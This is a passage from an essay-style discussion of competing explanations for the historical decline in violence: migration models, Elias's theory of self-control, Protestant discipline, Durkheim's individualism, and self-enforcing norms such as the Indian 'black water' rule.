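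"Hostility" in this model means withholding a small favour, since no agent can injure another. Agents also move at random, whereas real migrants often settle among their own people. De and colleagues accept that settling this way might not reduce hostility.

The model's mobility rates are also hard to match with real life. With a 2 percent chance of moving at each step, only about 15 percent of agents ever move before they die. With a 10 percent chance, about half do, and above that level cooperation collapses. Large modern populations can be at least this mobile and still cooperate. But the comparison is loose, because a "death" in a model of cultural change may represent someone giving up a habit.

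De and colleagues also compared the fifty American states. In states where more residents had been born elsewhere, people were more interested in foreign cultures (a correlation of 0.61) and less inclined to say that Americans should always buy American products (−0.65). These questions measure attitudes, not violence, and people who are already open to strangers may be more willing to move.

Mobility can also make violence more likely. A man who will soon leave has less reason to fear retaliation, and his new neighbours don't know his record. The cowboy and mining camps of the American frontier were full of newcomers, and *The Better Angels of Our Nature* describes such places as almost always violent, though they also had many young men and few police. In any case, the model explains the European decline poorly, because that decline was mostly a drop in fights between men who knew each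 other. It is more relevant to riots and feuds between clans.

### Elias and the habit of self-control

Elias combined incentives and values in one theory. From the late Middle Ages, kings punished plunder, took control of justice, and supported money and the enforcement of contracts, while better roads and clocks made trade easier. A nobleman now had more to gain from favour at court than from raiding his neighbour, and a merchant had to keep his customers. Both did better if they controlled their tempers and thought ahead. Over generations, parents taught this restraint to their children, until people felt ashamed of an outburst even when nobody would punish it. Elias found evidence in books of manners, which required more and more control over the body and its impulses over the centuries.

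On the strategic account, too, states and markets made restraint more advantageous, but nobody's desires had to change. Suppose Adam gets 5 from peace and 10 from robbing Ben. If either the threat of punishment by a court or his own conscience reduces the value of robbery by 8, robbery is worth only 2 to him and he keeps the peace. An observer cannot tell which of the two restrained him. If the court closes, however, Adam will rob Ben unless his conscience restrains him.

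A police strike is a natural test of this kind. According to *The Pacifist's Dilemma*, violence can "come roaring back" during one. This does not show that most people lack the habit of self-control, because crime could soar even if only one man in fifty had been holding back for fear of the police. Researchers would therefore need to count the people who took part as well as the crimes they committed.

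People who were only afraid of punishment should respond to a strike almost at once, whereas a habit should wear away slowly, perhaps as children grow up without learning it. A strike also makes people afraid of one another, and some may attack first without having lost their scruples, so robberies would be better evidence than fights.

Migration offers another test, because a man who moves from a lawless district to a well-policed one faces new incentives immediately but has the same upbringing. The findings on hockey players from remote prairie towns and southern students in Michigan suggest that the effects of upbringing persist after a move, while the history of Scots-Irish settlement in America suggests that violent norms fade where institutions are strong.

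Migrants also bring expectations, which are easy to mistake for values. A man who grew up among raiders may carry a knife in a safe town because he expects an attack, even if he hates fighting. A few peaceful years should change that expectation, but a taste for fighting should last longer. Since migrants usually choose where to go, the fairest test would be to study people who did not choose their destination, such as refugees whom officials assign to different towns.

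In England, recorded killings within the family fell much less than other killings. If people had become generally more self-controlled, they should have become less violent at home as well as in taverns. Unless medieval courts missed many killings at home, this suggests that the main change was in the reward for fighting other men in public.

### Protestant discipline and respect for the individual

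Some scholars credit the Reformation with the decline in violence. Protestant churches taught people to examine their consciences and supervised their members' conduct. The theory fits Amsterdam, where wealthy churchgoers gave up violence early, and Catholic Italy, where homicide stayed high for centuries. It fits Sweden less well, since Sweden had been largely Lutheran for decades by 1600, when Stockholm's homicide rate was still above 30. Italian homicide also fell steeply in the nineteenth century, although Italy remained Catholic. Even where the theory fits, Protestant discipline worked partly by punishment, because a congregation could shame or exclude a man who brawled.

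The French sociologist Émile Durkheim argued instead that people who value the family, clan or faith above the individual feel obliged to avenge any offence against the group. As people came to respect the individual more, these obligations weakened and killing declined. Unlike Elias's theory, this one does not require a stronger state, so it can more easily explain the decline in the Low Countries and colonial New England.

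Durkheim's theory implies that killings over honour should have fallen most, and they apparently did. But Elias's theory and the strategic models of honour imply the same, so this does not show which is right. Greater respect for every individual should also have protected wives and children, so the smaller fall in family killings is as much a problem for Durkheim's theory as for Elias's.

### Gentle values as a result of safety

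A more general objection to all these theories is that gentler values may result from safety rather than cause it. Parents who reluctantly teach their children the "code of the streets" can stop once the neighbourhood becomes safer, for whatever reason. Grueter reports that hostility to outsiders tends to diminish where people have material security and a welfare system. Surveys that find gentler attitudes in peaceful countries therefore cannot show whether the attitudes or the peace came first.

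Dates can help show whether safety changed people's values, because safety cannot explain a change that came before it. But values may matter even if they changed after safety improved. If policing first made a town safe and its people then became less willing to fight, a later cut in policing might cause little new violence.

### Norms that people have reason to follow

Explanations based on incentives and on values can overlap, because a norm can itself be an equilibrium. In some Indian ports, Hindus who sailed overseas became outcasts in their own community under a rule known as *kaala-paani*, or "black water". Suppose a Hindu merchant would gain 6 by sailing, but would lose 10 if everyone in his community shunned him, and proportionately less if only some did. He stays ashore if he expects more than 60 percent to shun him. People shun him partly because their neighbours would think badly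 of anyone who still dealt with him, so nobody gains by breaking the rule alone.

The rule also kept Hindus out of the Muslims' trade, so each group continued to need the other. In Gujarat, Hindus did not widely follow the rule until Muslim dominance of the trade had begun to decline. Jha suggests that people may have adopted such rules in response to growing competition.

A child who grows up with a norm like this may sincerely believe it is right. This value also creates an incentive for others, because sincere believers will shun offenders even when doing so is inconvenient. If most people in a town despise a man who draws a knife, he gains no standing by fighting, even if he would enjoy it. Parents then have a practical reason to teach their sons restraint, which produces more people who despise knife-fighters.

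Such norms can outlast the conditions that made them useful. Thirteen of Jha's medieval ports had silted up by 1901 and could no longer receive overseas ships, but they still had about as few riots as the other medieval ports. Jha also found that, in the months before elections in independent India, the old ports' advantage over other towns was greatest in states with weak competition between parties, where politicians needed minority votes less and so had less reason to protect minorities. Local norms apparently did more to keep the peace where people could rely least on the state.
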